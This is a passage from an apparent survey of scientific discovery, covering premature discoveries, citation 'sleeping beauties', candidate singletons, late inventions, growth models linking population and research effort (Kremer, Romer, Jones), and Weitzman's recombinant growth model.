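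Overlap causes more trouble for the chance models than for the claim about replaceability, because the models need a count of how many times each discovery was made, and two discoveries can be only partly the same. In 1954 Lester Ford and Delbert Fulkerson reported a theorem that the most a network can carry equals the capacity of its tightest bottleneck. Anton Kotzig independently proved a restricted version in a 1956 thesis, and some people also credit the theorem to Claude Shannon and his colleagues, who published on it that year. The theorem's grade is three if all of these discoveries count, two if Kotzig's version is too restricted, and one if only Ford and Fulkerson's counts. Any estimate of μ depends on hundreds of decisions like this one.

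## Delayed recognition and discoveries made only once, from 1972

We cannot list the discoveries that nobody made, but two kinds of case resemble them. In one, a person discovers something and for decades nobody else uses it or finds it again. In the other, an invention appears centuries after people had everything they needed to make it. Both are a problem for the view that a discovery becomes inevitable once its parts exist, because the parts existed and were evidently not enough.

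### Stent on premature discovery

People often call a neglected discovery "ahead of its time". In *Prematurity and Uniqueness in Scientific Discovery*, the molecular geneticist Stent (1972) asked whether the phrase explains the neglect or only restates it. He called a discovery premature if nobody can connect its implications to generally accepted knowledge through a series of simple logical steps. Other scientists may know of the discovery, and even admire it, but they can't do much with it.

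Mendel is the standard example of delayed recognition. He crossed pea plants, counted the offspring with each trait, and concluded from the ratios that parents pass on discrete hereditary units. Biologists in 1865 knew of nothing in the body that could be such a unit, and they weren't used to drawing conclusions from statistics. The geneticist Glass points out in *The Long Neglect of Genetic Discoveries and the Criterion of Prematurity* that they didn't know the cell nucleus mattered in heredity. By 1900 they had watched chromosomes divide under the microscope, and statistics had become common in biology, so they could connect Mendel's units to what they already knew.

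This explains why Mendel's paper had so little effect, but not why nobody repeated the discovery for thirty-five years. The experiments needed only plants, patience and arithmetic. A participant in *Examples of Highly Counterfactual Discoveries?* (2024), a discussion on the online forum LessWrong, remarked that somebody could have done them at almost any time in the last few thousand years. That counts against the idea that the discovery was inevitable. But as others in the discussion replied, Mendel's head start made little difference, because biologists took up his laws only when they were about to find them anyway.

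Stent thought Oswald Avery's case was even more striking. In 1944 Avery and two colleagues showed that DNA carries hereditary information in bacteria. Geneticists knew about the result, but most chemists believed DNA just repeated the same four units and so, like starch, could not carry a message. At a 1950 symposium on the first fifty years of genetics, only one of twenty essayists gave Avery more than a passing mention. Erwin Chargaff then showed that the proportions of the four units vary between species. When Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase found in 1952 that a virus injects mainly DNA into the bacteria it infects, geneticists accepted DNA almost at once.

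Avery's work did have admirers at the time. When Stent left it out of an earlier essay on the history of molecular genetics, a microbiologist complained in a letter to the editor, recalling "the excitement and enthusiasm" that had greeted Avery's paper. After Stent called the work premature in 1972, the geneticist Joshua Lederberg wrote a rebuttal, *Reply to Gunther Stent on Alleged 'Prematurity' of the Work of Avery*, which *Scientific American* didn't publish. But a discovery that excited people could still be premature by Stent's definition if they couldn't build on it.

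A bigger difficulty is that the definition fits errors just as well as neglected truths. Stent's examples of discoveries that were premature in 1972 were extrasensory perception and the claim that an animal could acquire another's memories from an injection of its tissue. Neither has held up. The chemist Michael Polanyi's theory of how gases stick to solids met with ridicule for decades before chemists accepted it, but he defended the people who had rejected it. He argued that science needs a strong presumption against evidence that contradicts the accepted view, because most such evidence turns out to be wrong. If he is right, a sensible policy will delay the acceptance of some true discoveries.

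Stent also disputed the belief that scientific discoveries are replaceable in a way that works of art are not. Chargaff had written that without Shakespeare we would have no *Timon of Athens*, but that what one scientist finds today others could find tomorrow. Stent replied that Shakespeare had taken the story of Timon from earlier writers, and that another dramatist might have reached the same insights. Nobody did so later because Shakespeare already had. This is Merton's argument about forestalled multiples, applied to plays.

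Stent admitted that others would have found the double helix without James Watson and Francis Crick. But he thought it would have emerged in pieces over many months or years, with one person proposing two strands, another the bonds between them, and several more publishing wrong structures. He thus conceded most of what defenders of replaceability argue. On Stent's account, Watson and Crick added speed and completeness. Speed can still matter a lot. As one LessWrong participant noted, if important discoveries have to come in sequence, making one a year early brings all the later ones forward by a year.

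### Measuring neglect

Eugene Garfield founded the Science Citation Index, for a long time the only citation database, so he was well placed to look for other discoveries that had been overlooked at first, as Mendel's was. He introduced the term "delayed recognition" in 1980. According to *Forsaking your own* (Mir and Ausloos, 2025), he later set a numerical test, under which a paper should have at most ten citations after ten years and ten times as many after twenty. He also asked readers for examples and checked them against the index. By 2004 he had become skeptical. He and Wolfgang Glänzel examined 450,000 papers from 1980 for *The Myth of Delayed Recognition?* (2004) and concluded that nearly all significant research is well cited within three to five years.

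In the same year van Raan (2004), in *Sleeping Beauties in science*, gave the phenomenon its popular name. A sleeping beauty is a paper that goes nearly uncited for years and then attracts many citations. Van Raan evaluated research for a living, and scientists had told him on quite a few occasions that their uncited papers were merely ahead of their time. Of about a million papers from 1988, he found 48 that received at most ten citations in their first ten years and more than twenty in the next four. He also fitted a formula for the number of such papers, N:

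N ∝ s^(−2.7) × c_s^(2.5) × c_w^(−6.6)

Here s is the length of the sleep, c_s the number of citations during it, and c_w the number in the four years afterwards. The number of papers falls by a factor of about 6.5 when s doubles, and by a factor of almost 100 when c_w doubles.

His most extreme case was a 1986 paper by Larry Romans on supergravity, which had no citations for ten years and then 64 in the next four. Joseph Polchinski's 1995 paper brought it to attention, but Polchinski had rediscovered the phenomenon himself before a colleague remembered Romans's paper. So this sleeping beauty is also a multiple, and string theorists got little benefit from Romans having been first.

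Van Raan's counts depend on where he set the cut-offs. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, replaced them with a single score, the beauty coefficient B. Let c_t be the number of citations a paper receives at age t, and t_m the age at which its yearly citations peak. A straight line joins the count in the year of publication, c_0, to the count at the peak, c_m:

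ℓ_t = c_0 + (c_m − c_0) × t / t_m

For each year up to the peak, subtract the paper's actual citations from the height of the line. Then divide by that year's citations, or by 1 if there were none, and add up the results:

B = Σ (ℓ_t − c_t) / max(1, c_t)

The division means that early citations pull the score down. Here is the calculation for an invented paper that peaks at age five:

| Age | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
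|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations that year | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Height of the line | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Shortfall | 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Shortfall after division | 0 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

The values in the bottom row add up to a B of 10. A paper whose citations rose exactly along the line would score 0, and a paper with no citations until it received ten at age fifty would score 245. Ke and colleagues date the awakening to the age at which the citations lie farthest from the line, here age four.

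They calculated B for 22.4 million papers in the sciences and social sciences, and separately for 384,649 papers in physics journals. Most papers had low scores, but no gap in the scores separated sleeping beauties from ordinary papers, so how common sleeping beauties are depends on the cutoff chosen. Van Raan (2015), in *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences*, found that of 989,205 physics papers with no citations in their first five years, only 52 averaged five or more citations a year over the next two years. *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019), which also counted papers with a few early citations, put the chance that a paper would awaken at about one in a thousand.

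The most important finding for recombination is that about 80 percent of the thousand highest-scoring papers received at least three-quarters of their citations from other fields. This looks like good evidence that ideas can lie unused in one field until somebody in another field needs them.

### Late importance or a change of fashion?

The pattern might also arise by chance. Burrell (2005), in *Are "sleeping beauties" to be expected?*, pointed out that if citation is a random process, some papers will go from few citations to many without anyone having newly recognized their value. Ke and colleagues tested two simple models of chance. When they randomly reshuffled the citations among the physics papers, no paper scored above 30, whereas one real paper scored 1,722. A model in which already-cited papers attract more citations also fell far short of the highest real scores. So neither model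 can explain the extreme cases.

Fashion is harder to rule out as an explanation. Garfield's 1980 paper on delayed recognition had only ten citations by 2004, excluding self-citations. After van Raan described the same phenomenon as "sleeping beauties", Garfield's paper received 187 more, and Mir and Ausloos found that 141 of these came from papers that also cited van Raan. Researchers had not discovered any missing piece of knowledge in the meantime. The name probably helped, although van Raan also had measurements from a much larger database.

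A low citation count doesn't always mean neglect. Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on what statisticians now call principal component analysis, a way of summarizing many variables with a few, was rarely cited until 2002, by Ke and colleagues' measure. But Harold Hotelling had developed the technique independently in the 1930s, and statisticians had used it for decades before people began to cite Pearson for it. Wayne Zachary's 1977 study of friendships in a small group became famous because network scientists adopted his data as a standard test for their methods, which hardly shows that the study was ahead of its time.

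A better example of a missing part is the method for making graphite oxide that William Hummers and Richard Offeman published in 1958. Citations to their paper began to rise sharply in 2007, soon after physicists isolated graphene, a single layer of graphite, and gave chemists a new reason to use the method.

Patent citations provide a check from outside the scientific literature. Ke (2018), in *Comparing scientific and technological impact of biomedical research*, used them to calculate the beauty coefficient for 852,919 papers and again found scores spread over three orders of magnitude. According to the Brazilian science magazine Pesquisa FAPESP, van Raan's later work found that 16 percent of sleeping beauties in physics awoke when patents mentioned them. Inventors may have found a use for these papers before other scientists did, though a patent examiner or attorney could also have added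 the reference.

*Delayed Recognition; the Co-citation Perspective* (2020) comes closest to measuring recombination, because it looks at pairs of papers instead of single ones. It identifies 1,196 pairs, mostly in biochemistry, genetics and molecular biology, that other papers rarely cited together for years and then often did. Both papers in each pair were in print long before many people put them together.

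### Rediscovery without contact

In 1922 the botanist John Willis and the statistician Udny Yule noticed that most biological genera contain very few species while a few contain a great many. Yule explained this with a model in which each species produces new species at rate s and each genus produces new genera at rate g. A genus of age t then has about e^(st) species, but the share of genera that old falls off as e^(−gt). The number of genera with n species is therefore proportional to n^(−(1 + g/s)), which is a power law.

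In 1955 Herbert Simon used a slight variant of Yule's model for the words in a book. With probability α the next word is new, and otherwise it repeats an old word, with common words more likely to be repeated. Distinct words correspond to genera and their occurrences to species, with g = α and s = 1 − α. Price applied the model to scientific citations in 1976. In 1999 Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert used it to explain why some points in a network have so many links, and called it preferential attachment.

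*Re-inventing Willis* presents this as a history of reinvention, but not every step was independent. Simon knew Yule's paper and named the resulting distribution after him, and Price took the model from Simon. Physicists then arrived at it independently in 1992 and again in 1999, when the idea had been in print for over seventy years. Its repeated discovery suggests that Barabási and Albert were replaceable as its inventors. It also means that the idea had failed to reach people who needed it, as one would expect if connections between fields matter.

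Stephenson and Macomber (2026), in *Convergent Discovery of Critical Phenomena Mathematics Across Disciplines*, argue that the same thing happened on a larger scale. They count between six and twelve fields, among them cardiology, finance and machine learning, that developed similar mathematics for detecting when a system is close to a sudden change. Between 1987 and 2010 these fields cited each other much less than they would have under random mixing. But they classify only one of their six clearest cases, the analysis of power grids, as independent without qualification. A statistical physicist led the group that devised the method used in cardiology, and the neuroscientists cited earlier work from physics. Fields that rarely cite each other may still have been in contact.

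An idea can get lost because it has no use yet. In 1979 Michael O'Nan and Leonard Scott independently proved a theorem about groups of permutations. Most of the theorem turned out to be in an 1870 book by Camille Jordan. Whitty cites the suggestion that nobody had pursued Jordan's result because it had little use until mathematicians had nearly finished classifying the building blocks of finite groups. Unlike Mendel's laws, Jordan's result fitted with what his contemporaries knew.

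### Looking for singletons

A singleton in the strong sense would be a discovery that nobody else was close to making. A favorite candidate is Albert Einstein's general theory of relativity, which explains gravity as the curvature of space and time. Einstein considered his earlier special theory ripe for discovery in 1905, but nobody else clearly discovered the general theory independently.

The LessWrong participants disagreed about general relativity. One left it off a list of candidates for discoveries made only once, considering it a known multiple. Another answered that only Gunnar Nordström and David Hilbert had come close, and that both had drawn on Einstein's unfinished work. Hilbert presented his equations in November 1915, within days of Einstein, but he had heard Einstein lecture on the theory that summer, so his work is little evidence of what would have happened without Einstein.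 Nordström had his own relativistic theory of gravity by 1913, but it implied that gravity doesn't bend light, and observations of an eclipse in 1919 contradicted it.

Without Einstein, someone else might still have found general relativity, because astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit didn't quite fit Newton's theory. But after 1915 nobody needed to look for an explanation. Physicists later derived general relativity from quantum field theory, but they already knew which equations they were trying to reach.

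Similar doubts affect most of the other candidates in the discussion.

| Candidate | Closest rival or precursor | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Germ theory of disease (Louis Pasteur, 1860s) | Robert Koch, who showed in 1876 that a bacterium causes anthrax | Koch could build on Pasteur's work |
| Vulcanized rubber (Charles Goodyear, 1839) | Thomas Hancock, who patented it in England | Hancock had examined samples of Goodyear's rubber |
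| Continental drift (Alfred Wegener, 1912) | Frank Taylor, who proposed moving continents in 1910 | Geologists accepted the idea only in the 1960s, with new evidence from the sea floor |
| Penicillin (Alexander Fleming, 1928) | Researchers who had noticed some thirty years earlier that mold kills bacteria | Fleming did not turn it into a usable drug; a team at Oxford did, over a decade later |
| Information theory (Claude Shannon, 1948) | Harry Nyquist, about twenty years earlier | Norbert Wiener and others published similar formulas at about the same time, but not Shannon's main theorem on coding |
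| Chaos in simple equations (Edward Lorenz, 1961) | Yoshisuke Ueda, who saw chaotic behavior on an analog computer the same year | Computers were spreading, so others would soon have run into it |

Publication gives rivals a reason to stop looking for the same thing. A singleton is therefore hard to verify unless, as one participant observed, people neglected it for a long time after its discovery. The most informative cases are those in which other researchers didn't hear about the discovery.

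Évariste Galois died in 1832, but his work on what became group theory appeared in print only in 1846. Augustin-Louis Cauchy worked on permutations during those years without reaching Galois's central ideas. Fourteen years isn't very long, but it does test whether someone else would have found these ideas independently, because few mathematicians knew that Galois already had.

Antonie van Leeuwenhoek discovered microorganisms in the 1670s with lenses he made by a secret method, and other makers took decades to match them. Robert Hooke still saw the organisms in 1677, after Leeuwenhoek had reported them, so they were evidently harder to discover than to confirm.

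The longest-running example in the discussion of a discovery that may have been made only once was that the Earth is a sphere. Greek thinkers worked this out by the fourth century BC, and according to a history quoted in the discussion, everyone else learned it from them directly or indirectly. Chinese scholars had two thousand years of written astronomy but still hadn't reached the idea when Jesuit missionaries brought it in the sixteenth century. Some participants found it hard to believe that sailors had never noticed. Others pointed out that most civilizations able to make the discovery could have heard of it from Greece, which leaves very few independent trials, although China's large and learned population did go without the idea for a very long time.

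### Inventions that came late

Physicians had listened to their patients' bodies for thousands of years before René Laennec made the first stethoscope, a simple tube, in 1816. He was reluctant to put his ear to a woman's chest, and he reportedly got the idea for the tube from watching children play with sticks. Making flutes had given him some of the skill he needed. He had also learned to tap patients' chests and listen for fluid, a technique Leopold Auenbrugger had borrowed from wine merchants, who tapped barrels to test them. No one else is known to have invented the stethoscope independently. The elements Laennec combined were very common, but they came from music, children's games and the wine trade, where physicians had little reason to look.

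The bicycle is a more complicated case. In 1817 Karl von Drais built a steerable two-wheeler that the rider pushed along with his feet. People had been making wheels for about five thousand years, and the machine was mostly wood, so a good cartwright could probably have built one centuries earlier. Perhaps nobody tried because it isn't obvious that a person can balance on two wheels in line until somebody does it. No close rival to Drais is known, but his machine became public almost immediately, so anyone who had the same idea later would have looked like an imitator.

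More than one person had a claim to the later improvements. Pierre Lallement and the Michaux workshop in Paris both have a claim to the pedal bicycle of the 1860s, and Harry Lawson designed a bicycle with a chain to the rear wheel several years before John Kemp Starley's successful model of 1885. These versions also depended on better steel, bearings and chains, so their timing is less surprising. John Boyd Dunlop invented the air-filled tire in 1888 but lost his patent when it emerged that Robert Thomson had patented the same thing in the 1840s. Thomson had made his tires for carriages, and they had never caught on.

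## Population size in models of economic growth, from 1990

If an invention like the bicycle can wait centuries for somebody to think of it, a larger population could shorten the wait, because more people might have the idea. Since about 1990, economists have built models of growth on this possibility. The models describe only how fast a whole population adds to its knowledge, and leave out who made a discovery and whether somebody else would have made it.

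### Why ideas differ from objects

The owner of a factory that makes 100 cars a day can double its output by putting up an identical building and hiring as many workers again, but nobody has to design the car or invent the assembly line a second time. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, a magazine essay, uses this example to explain the work for which the economist Paul Romer won a Nobel Prize. Economists call most goods rival, because one person's use of them leaves less for others. Ideas are nonrival, so a million office workers who each need their own computer can all use a spreadsheet program that was written once.

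*Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer 1989; journal publication 1990) described technology as nonrival but "partially excludable". Patents and secrecy can keep others from using an idea for a while, which gives firms a reason to pay for research.

Each extra person needs their own tools and food, but everyone can use anything they invent. Income per person therefore depends on the number of machines per person and on the total number of ideas, rather than the number of ideas per person.

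### A million years of population growth

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, tested this against nearly the whole of human history. He assumed that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are. If A is the level of technology, p the population and g each person's research productivity, then

growth rate of A = g × p

He took his second assumption from Malthus: population rises whenever income is above a certain level, and falls when income is below it. Output is A × p^α × T^(1 − α), where T is the fixed amount of land and α is less than 1, so crowding more people onto the land lowers income per person. Income stays constant only if population grows 1/(1 − α) times as fast as technology. Putting the two assumptions together gives

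growth rate of p = g × p / (1 − α)

In Kremer's model, the population growth rate doubles whenever the population doubles, whereas with compound interest the growth rate stays the same as the total grows. His estimates of world population fit this fairly well. The last column shows what the growth rate would be if it rose by 0.524 percentage points for every billion people, the slope Kremer estimated.

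| Year | Population (millions) | Actual growth per year afterwards | Growth in proportion to population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BC | 0.125 | 0.0003% | 0.00007% |
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045% | 0.002% |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.056% | 0.089% |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25% | 0.22% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% | 0.85% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% | 2.3% |

The figures before 200 BC come from archaeology and are very rough. Kremer points out that random errors should hide the pattern rather than create it, because an estimate that is too low makes the growth that follows look too fast. He found the same relationship in three other sets of estimates.

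In 1960 the engineer Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues extended a similar curve into the future and concluded, presumably as a joke, that world population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth had begun to slow by the 1970s. Kremer's fuller model allows for this slowdown. In the model, technology eventually improves faster than people can multiply, so incomes rise, and richer people have fewer children.

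A good fit doesn't show that population drives technology, because technology might speed up by itself and population might merely follow. Kremer calculated that, without any effect of population, technology's growth rate would have to rise about eightfold with each doubling of technology to match the historical data. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, but its growth rate didn't rise nearly that much.

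### Land masses cut off by the sea

Kremer's other test compares regions that lost almost all contact with each other around 10,000 BC, when melting ice raised the seas. These were the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island, near Tasmania. If they started with similar technology and population densities, the larger regions had more potential inventors, and their technology should have advanced faster.

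In 1500, soon after Columbus restored contact, the regions ranked in technology as Kremer's model predicts. The Old World had the most advanced technology. The Americas had cities, farming and elaborate calendars, while Australians lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. Kremer puts the probability of the four inhabited regions falling into this order by chance at 1 in 24, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

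He also predicted how densely people would live in each region, after choosing g to match the Old World.

| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² in 1500 | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84.0 | 4.85 | Chosen to match |
| Americas | 38.4 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |

The prediction for the Americas is too low by a factor of six. Kremer suggests several possible reasons, including differences in land quality and his treatment of sub-Saharan Africa as part of the Old World, even though the Sahara allowed very little contact between the two.

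The odds of 1 in 24 are also weaker evidence than they sound. They assume that without an effect of population every order was equally likely, but a bigger land mass also has, for example, more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate and a wider range of climates. With only five cases, all of which historians already knew about, nobody can separate the effects of these advantages from the effect of having more inventors. The Tasmanians also lost the ability to make bone tools, whereas in Kremer's basic model technology is never lost.

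### More researchers without faster growth

The models for modern economies use a more general equation:

dA/dt = θ L^λ A^φ

The left side is the amount of new technology per year. L is the number of researchers and θ is a constant. The exponent λ sets how much output rises when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as much. If they partly duplicate each other's work, λ is below 1. For Price's blindfolded men, who picked only 37 percent more apples when their number doubled, λ is about 0.45.

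The exponent φ describes how existing knowledge affects new discovery. When φ is positive, earlier discoveries make researchers more productive, as calculus helped physicists. When it is negative, earlier researchers have already made the easier discoveries, and the remaining ones take more work.

Romer's model sets both exponents to 1. Dividing the equation by A then gives a growth rate of θL, so doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate forever. (Only people with the education to do research count, which is why Romer concluded that a large population isn't enough for growth.)

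Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, objected that Romer's model does not fit the record of industrialized countries. Research effort in the United States has risen about twentyfold since the 1930s. The model implies that technology should now be improving twenty times as fast as it did then, but the rate of improvement has stayed flat or fallen.

Jones's solution was to let φ be less than 1, which gives what economists call a semi-endogenous growth model. Dividing the general equation by A gives

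growth rate of A = θ L^λ / A^(1 − φ)

Now both the top and the bottom of the fraction increase over time. The growth rate can stay constant only if they increase equally fast. If researchers grow at rate n, the top grows at λn. If technology grows at rate g_A, the bottom grows at (1 − φ)g_A. Setting these equal gives

g_A = λn / (1 − φ)

With λ = 1, φ = −2 and researchers growing at 3 percent a year, technology grows at 3/3 = 1 percent a year. This rate depends on how fast the number of researchers grows, not on the number itself. Worlds with ten million and a hundred million researchers have the same long-run growth if both numbers rise at 3 percent a year, although the second has a higher level of technology throughout. Jones (1998), reviewing these models in *Growth*, wrote that the size of a population generally affects either the long-run growth rate or the long-run level of income.

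### A thousand times as many researchers

If the number of researchers jumped a thousandfold overnight and then kept growing at 3 percent a year, with the same exponents, technology would at first improve a thousand times as fast as before. But each doubling of A would cut the growth rate to an eighth, since A^(1 − φ) is A³, so the burst would soon fade.

| Time after the jump | Technology compared with its old path | Growth rate at that time |
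|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.1 times | 33% |
| 10 years | 6.4 times | 3.8% |
| 50 years | 9.2 times | 1.3% |
| 100 years | 9.8 times | 1.05% |
| Long run | 10 times | 1% |

A thousand times more researchers eventually produce only ten times the technology, because technology rises with the cube root of the number of researchers. But the first year brings as much progress as 115 years would have brought at the old rate.

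The long-run gain is tenfold for any λ, provided that technology still grows at 1 percent and the number of researchers at 3 percent. The gain is 1,000 raised to the power λ/(1 − φ), and on a steady path that exponent equals growth in technology divided by growth in researchers, here one-third. If duplication is so severe that λ is only 0.5, φ has to be −0.5 to fit the same growth rates. The long-run gain is still tenfold, but it arrives more slowly.

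With λ fixed at 1, a thousandfold rise in the number of researchers raises technology a thousandfold in the long run if φ is 0, and a millionfold if φ is 0.5.

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

The value of −2 comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*. They defined research productivity as a technology's growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers working on it, which they estimated by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers.

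The best-known case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Sustaining that growth of about 35 percent a year took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971, so research productivity fell by about 7 percent a year. In farming, yields of the main American crops grew by about 1.5 percent a year between 1969 and 2009, while research effort rose between sixfold and 24-fold, depending on the crop. For the whole US economy, research productivity fell by about 5 percent a year.

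Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, converted these results into values of φ, assuming that λ is 1. The value is about −2 for the economy as a whole and −5 or −6 for corn and soybeans. Chips are the most famous example of ideas getting harder to find, but their value of 0.8 is the highest in the study, which means that ideas got harder to find most slowly for chips, relative to the progress made. The value is so high because chip density rose by a factor of millions while research effort rose by a factor of 18. Each doubling of density made the next doubling only about 15 percent harder.

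That contrast depends on what we count as constant progress. A commentator in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* asked why constant percentage growth should be the benchmark. The average researcher in 2014 added far more transistors per chip than the average researcher in 1971. This objection holds for chips but not for the whole economy. When φ is below zero, each researcher adds less than earlier researchers did, even in absolute terms.

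The larger dispute is over whether growth measures ideas at all, since a better seed, for example, raises yields only if farmers buy it. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, followed the patents of all US firms over 45 years and found that patents per unit of research input had risen. Faster growth in a firm's patenting was still associated with faster productivity growth, about as strongly as before. The part of firms' growth that patenting doesn't explain had declined. According to Asterisk, an earlier version of the study found that the average firm's patents per research dollar had risen by about 50 percent since 1977, though the data were too variable to be sure of any increase.

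The number of patents could have risen only because firms now patent smaller advances or have changed how they file. Fort and colleagues also counted breakthrough patents, defined as those whose text differs from that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones. Firms produced three times as many of these per research dollar as in 1977. This partly answers the objection, although later patents can share a patent's vocabulary without building on its idea.

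Asterisk attributes the slowdown to markets, in which more productive firms no longer take customers from less productive ones as they used to. In Henrich's terms, Americans would then be inventing as well as ever but innovating less, since their inventions don't spread. *The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025), a US Census Bureau working paper, also found that research in American manufacturing had become more effective between 1976 and 2018. It concluded that new technology goes out of date faster and that competition between firms' technologies has increased sharply. A firm can then gain much more from its research than the economy does, because part of the firm's gain comes at its rivals' expense.

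The number of researchers may also be misleading. In *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, Ekerdt and Wu (2024) argue that the people best suited to research tend to enter it first, so its expansion brought in people with less ability for it. They estimate from earnings data that average ability among researchers has fallen substantially, which would explain much of the apparent fall in research productivity. Earnings are an indirect measure of ability, but the argument shows a weakness in counting researchers as if they were all alike. If effective research effort had grown by 2 percent a year instead of 3, the ratio λ/(1 − φ) would be one-half, and the forecast rise in technology from a thousandfold increase in researchers would be about 32-fold instead of tenfold.

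Kremer's history also fits badly with a φ of −2. If λ is 1 and land accounts for a third of output, that value implies that population growth should not have accelerated. Kremer arrived at a φ of 0.4 and a λ of 1.2. Part of the gap arises because he used growth in the whole population, about 1 percent a year, whereas the number of researchers has grown much faster because a rising share of people do research. For most of history there were no professional researchers, and farmers and craftsmen did the inventing, so the two sets of estimates may describe different activities.

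### When the population shrinks

The number of researchers can grow faster than the population for a long time, but not forever. Jones estimated roughly how much different sources contributed to the 2 percent annual growth in US income per person since the 1950s. Population growth contributed only 0.3 percentage points, the rising share of people in research 0.7, and longer schooling 0.5. The other 0.5 came from more people having jobs and from less discrimination, which let women and Black Americans into work that suited their talents. All of these sources except population growth have an upper limit. Years of schooling, for example, are limited by the length of a lifetime.

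Population growth is also ending in many countries. A population needs slightly more than two children per woman to replace itself. Between 2015 and 2020, the fertility rate was 1.7 in high-income countries and in China, and 1.3 in Italy and Spain.

Jones worked out what happens if the number of researchers shrinks at a constant rate η. If technology starts at level A₀ and is growing at rate g₀, it approaches a ceiling of

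A₀ × [1 + (1 − φ)g₀ / (λη)]^(1/(1 − φ))

With λ = 1, φ = −2, growth starting at 1 percent and researchers declining by 1 percent a year, the ceiling is 4^(1/3), or about 1.6 times today's level. Romer's more optimistic model also has a ceiling, at about 2.7 times today's level. Both ceilings exist because a shrinking population can do only a finite amount of research. At a 1 percent annual decline, all future research adds up to 100 years of work at today's number of researchers. Jones calls this outcome the "Empty Planet", after a 2019 book on population decline.

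One reply is that researchers could get better instead of more numerous. Jones doubts that they could keep improving indefinitely. Twenty years of education make a researcher more productive by some fixed amount, and twenty years of education bring the next generation only to the same level. For researchers' quality to keep growing exponentially, children whose parents know twice as much would have to learn twice as much per hour.

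A more promising reply is that most people who could do research never get the chance. The world has fewer than ten million full-time researchers, one or two for every thousand people, and in 2016 women made up less than 12 percent of American inventors. If the population shrank by 1 percent a year, a tenfold increase in the share of people doing research would keep the number of researchers steady for about 230 years. Growth would still slow, because when φ is below 1, a constant number of researchers produces ever smaller percentage gains. AI systems that do research could also increase L without more births.

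The ceiling follows only if the decline never stops. Birth rates are hard to extrapolate over two centuries, and von Foerster's curve went wrong within two decades.

### Heads without connections

All these models count people and leave out who is in contact with whom. Jones warns against applying them to single countries, because Luxembourg's growth, for example, also depends on ideas from elsewhere. L therefore has to include everyone whose ideas can reach a place, but the models provide no way to identify them. Kremer could use the sea as a boundary, but he assumed that technology spread instantly within each land mass, such as from Portugal to Korea in the Old World.

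Everybody can use a nonrival idea, but some people may not have heard of it. The physicists who reinvented Yule's model, for example, didn't know it already existed. If a thousand villages never communicate, each may have to invent the same plow, and the thousandth village adds almost nothing to what people know. If the villages are in contact, they can share the invention and work on other things.

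The equation can represent this difference only through its constants. Isolation would show up as a lower λ or θ, and contact might push λ above 1. Kremer cites the economist Simon Kuznets's argument that people in larger populations invent more per person because they have more intellectual contact and can specialize. But economists estimate these constants from totals, so they can't tell whether a low λ means that researchers are poorly connected or that they are all working on the same few problems. Better communication would help in the first case but might make the second worse. The models also reduce all knowledge to the single number A, so they can't represent one idea combining with another, as the combinatorial models that economists developed from the late 1990s do.

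## Mathematical models of recombination, from 1998

A set of n ideas contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so ten ideas make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950. If an invention can use any number of existing ideas, there are 2^n possible combinations, because each idea is either used or left out. Thirty-three ideas give about 8.6 billion combinations, more than the number of people alive, and each additional idea doubles the total. No population grows that fast, so anyone who models invention as recombination has to explain why inventions don't arrive much faster than they do.

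### Weitzman's research budget

Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, compared invention to the work of an agricultural research station, where breeders cross existing plant varieties to get better ones. Tsur and Zemel (2006), in *Endogenous Recombinant Growth*, restate his model before extending it. In its simplest form it works like this:

1. A society has A useful ideas, which make A(A − 1)/2 pairs.
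2. Each new idea can pair with all the old ones. If A rises from 100 to 110, for example, 1,045 new pairs appear. Call this number H.
3. The society spends a fixed share s of its output Y on research and divides the money equally, so each new pair gets sY/H.
4. Each pair turns into a useful idea with probability π, which rises with the money spent on it.
5. The society therefore gains H × π(sY/H) useful ideas, adds them to A, and starts again.

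We can see what limits the society by using a simple formula for the probability, π(x) = x/(1 + x), where x is the money spent on a pair.

| New pairs (H) | Useful ideas from a budget of 100 | Useful ideas from a budget of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1 | 9.5 |
| 100 | 50 | 67 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 167 |
| 10,000 | 99 | 196 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 200 |

With only ten pairs, doubling the budget hardly helps, because nearly every pair already succeeds. With a million pairs, each gets very little money, and its chance of success is roughly proportional to that money, or c × sY/H for some constant c. The H pairs together then produce about c × sY useful ideas, so doubling the budget doubles that number, but adding more pairs doesn't change it.

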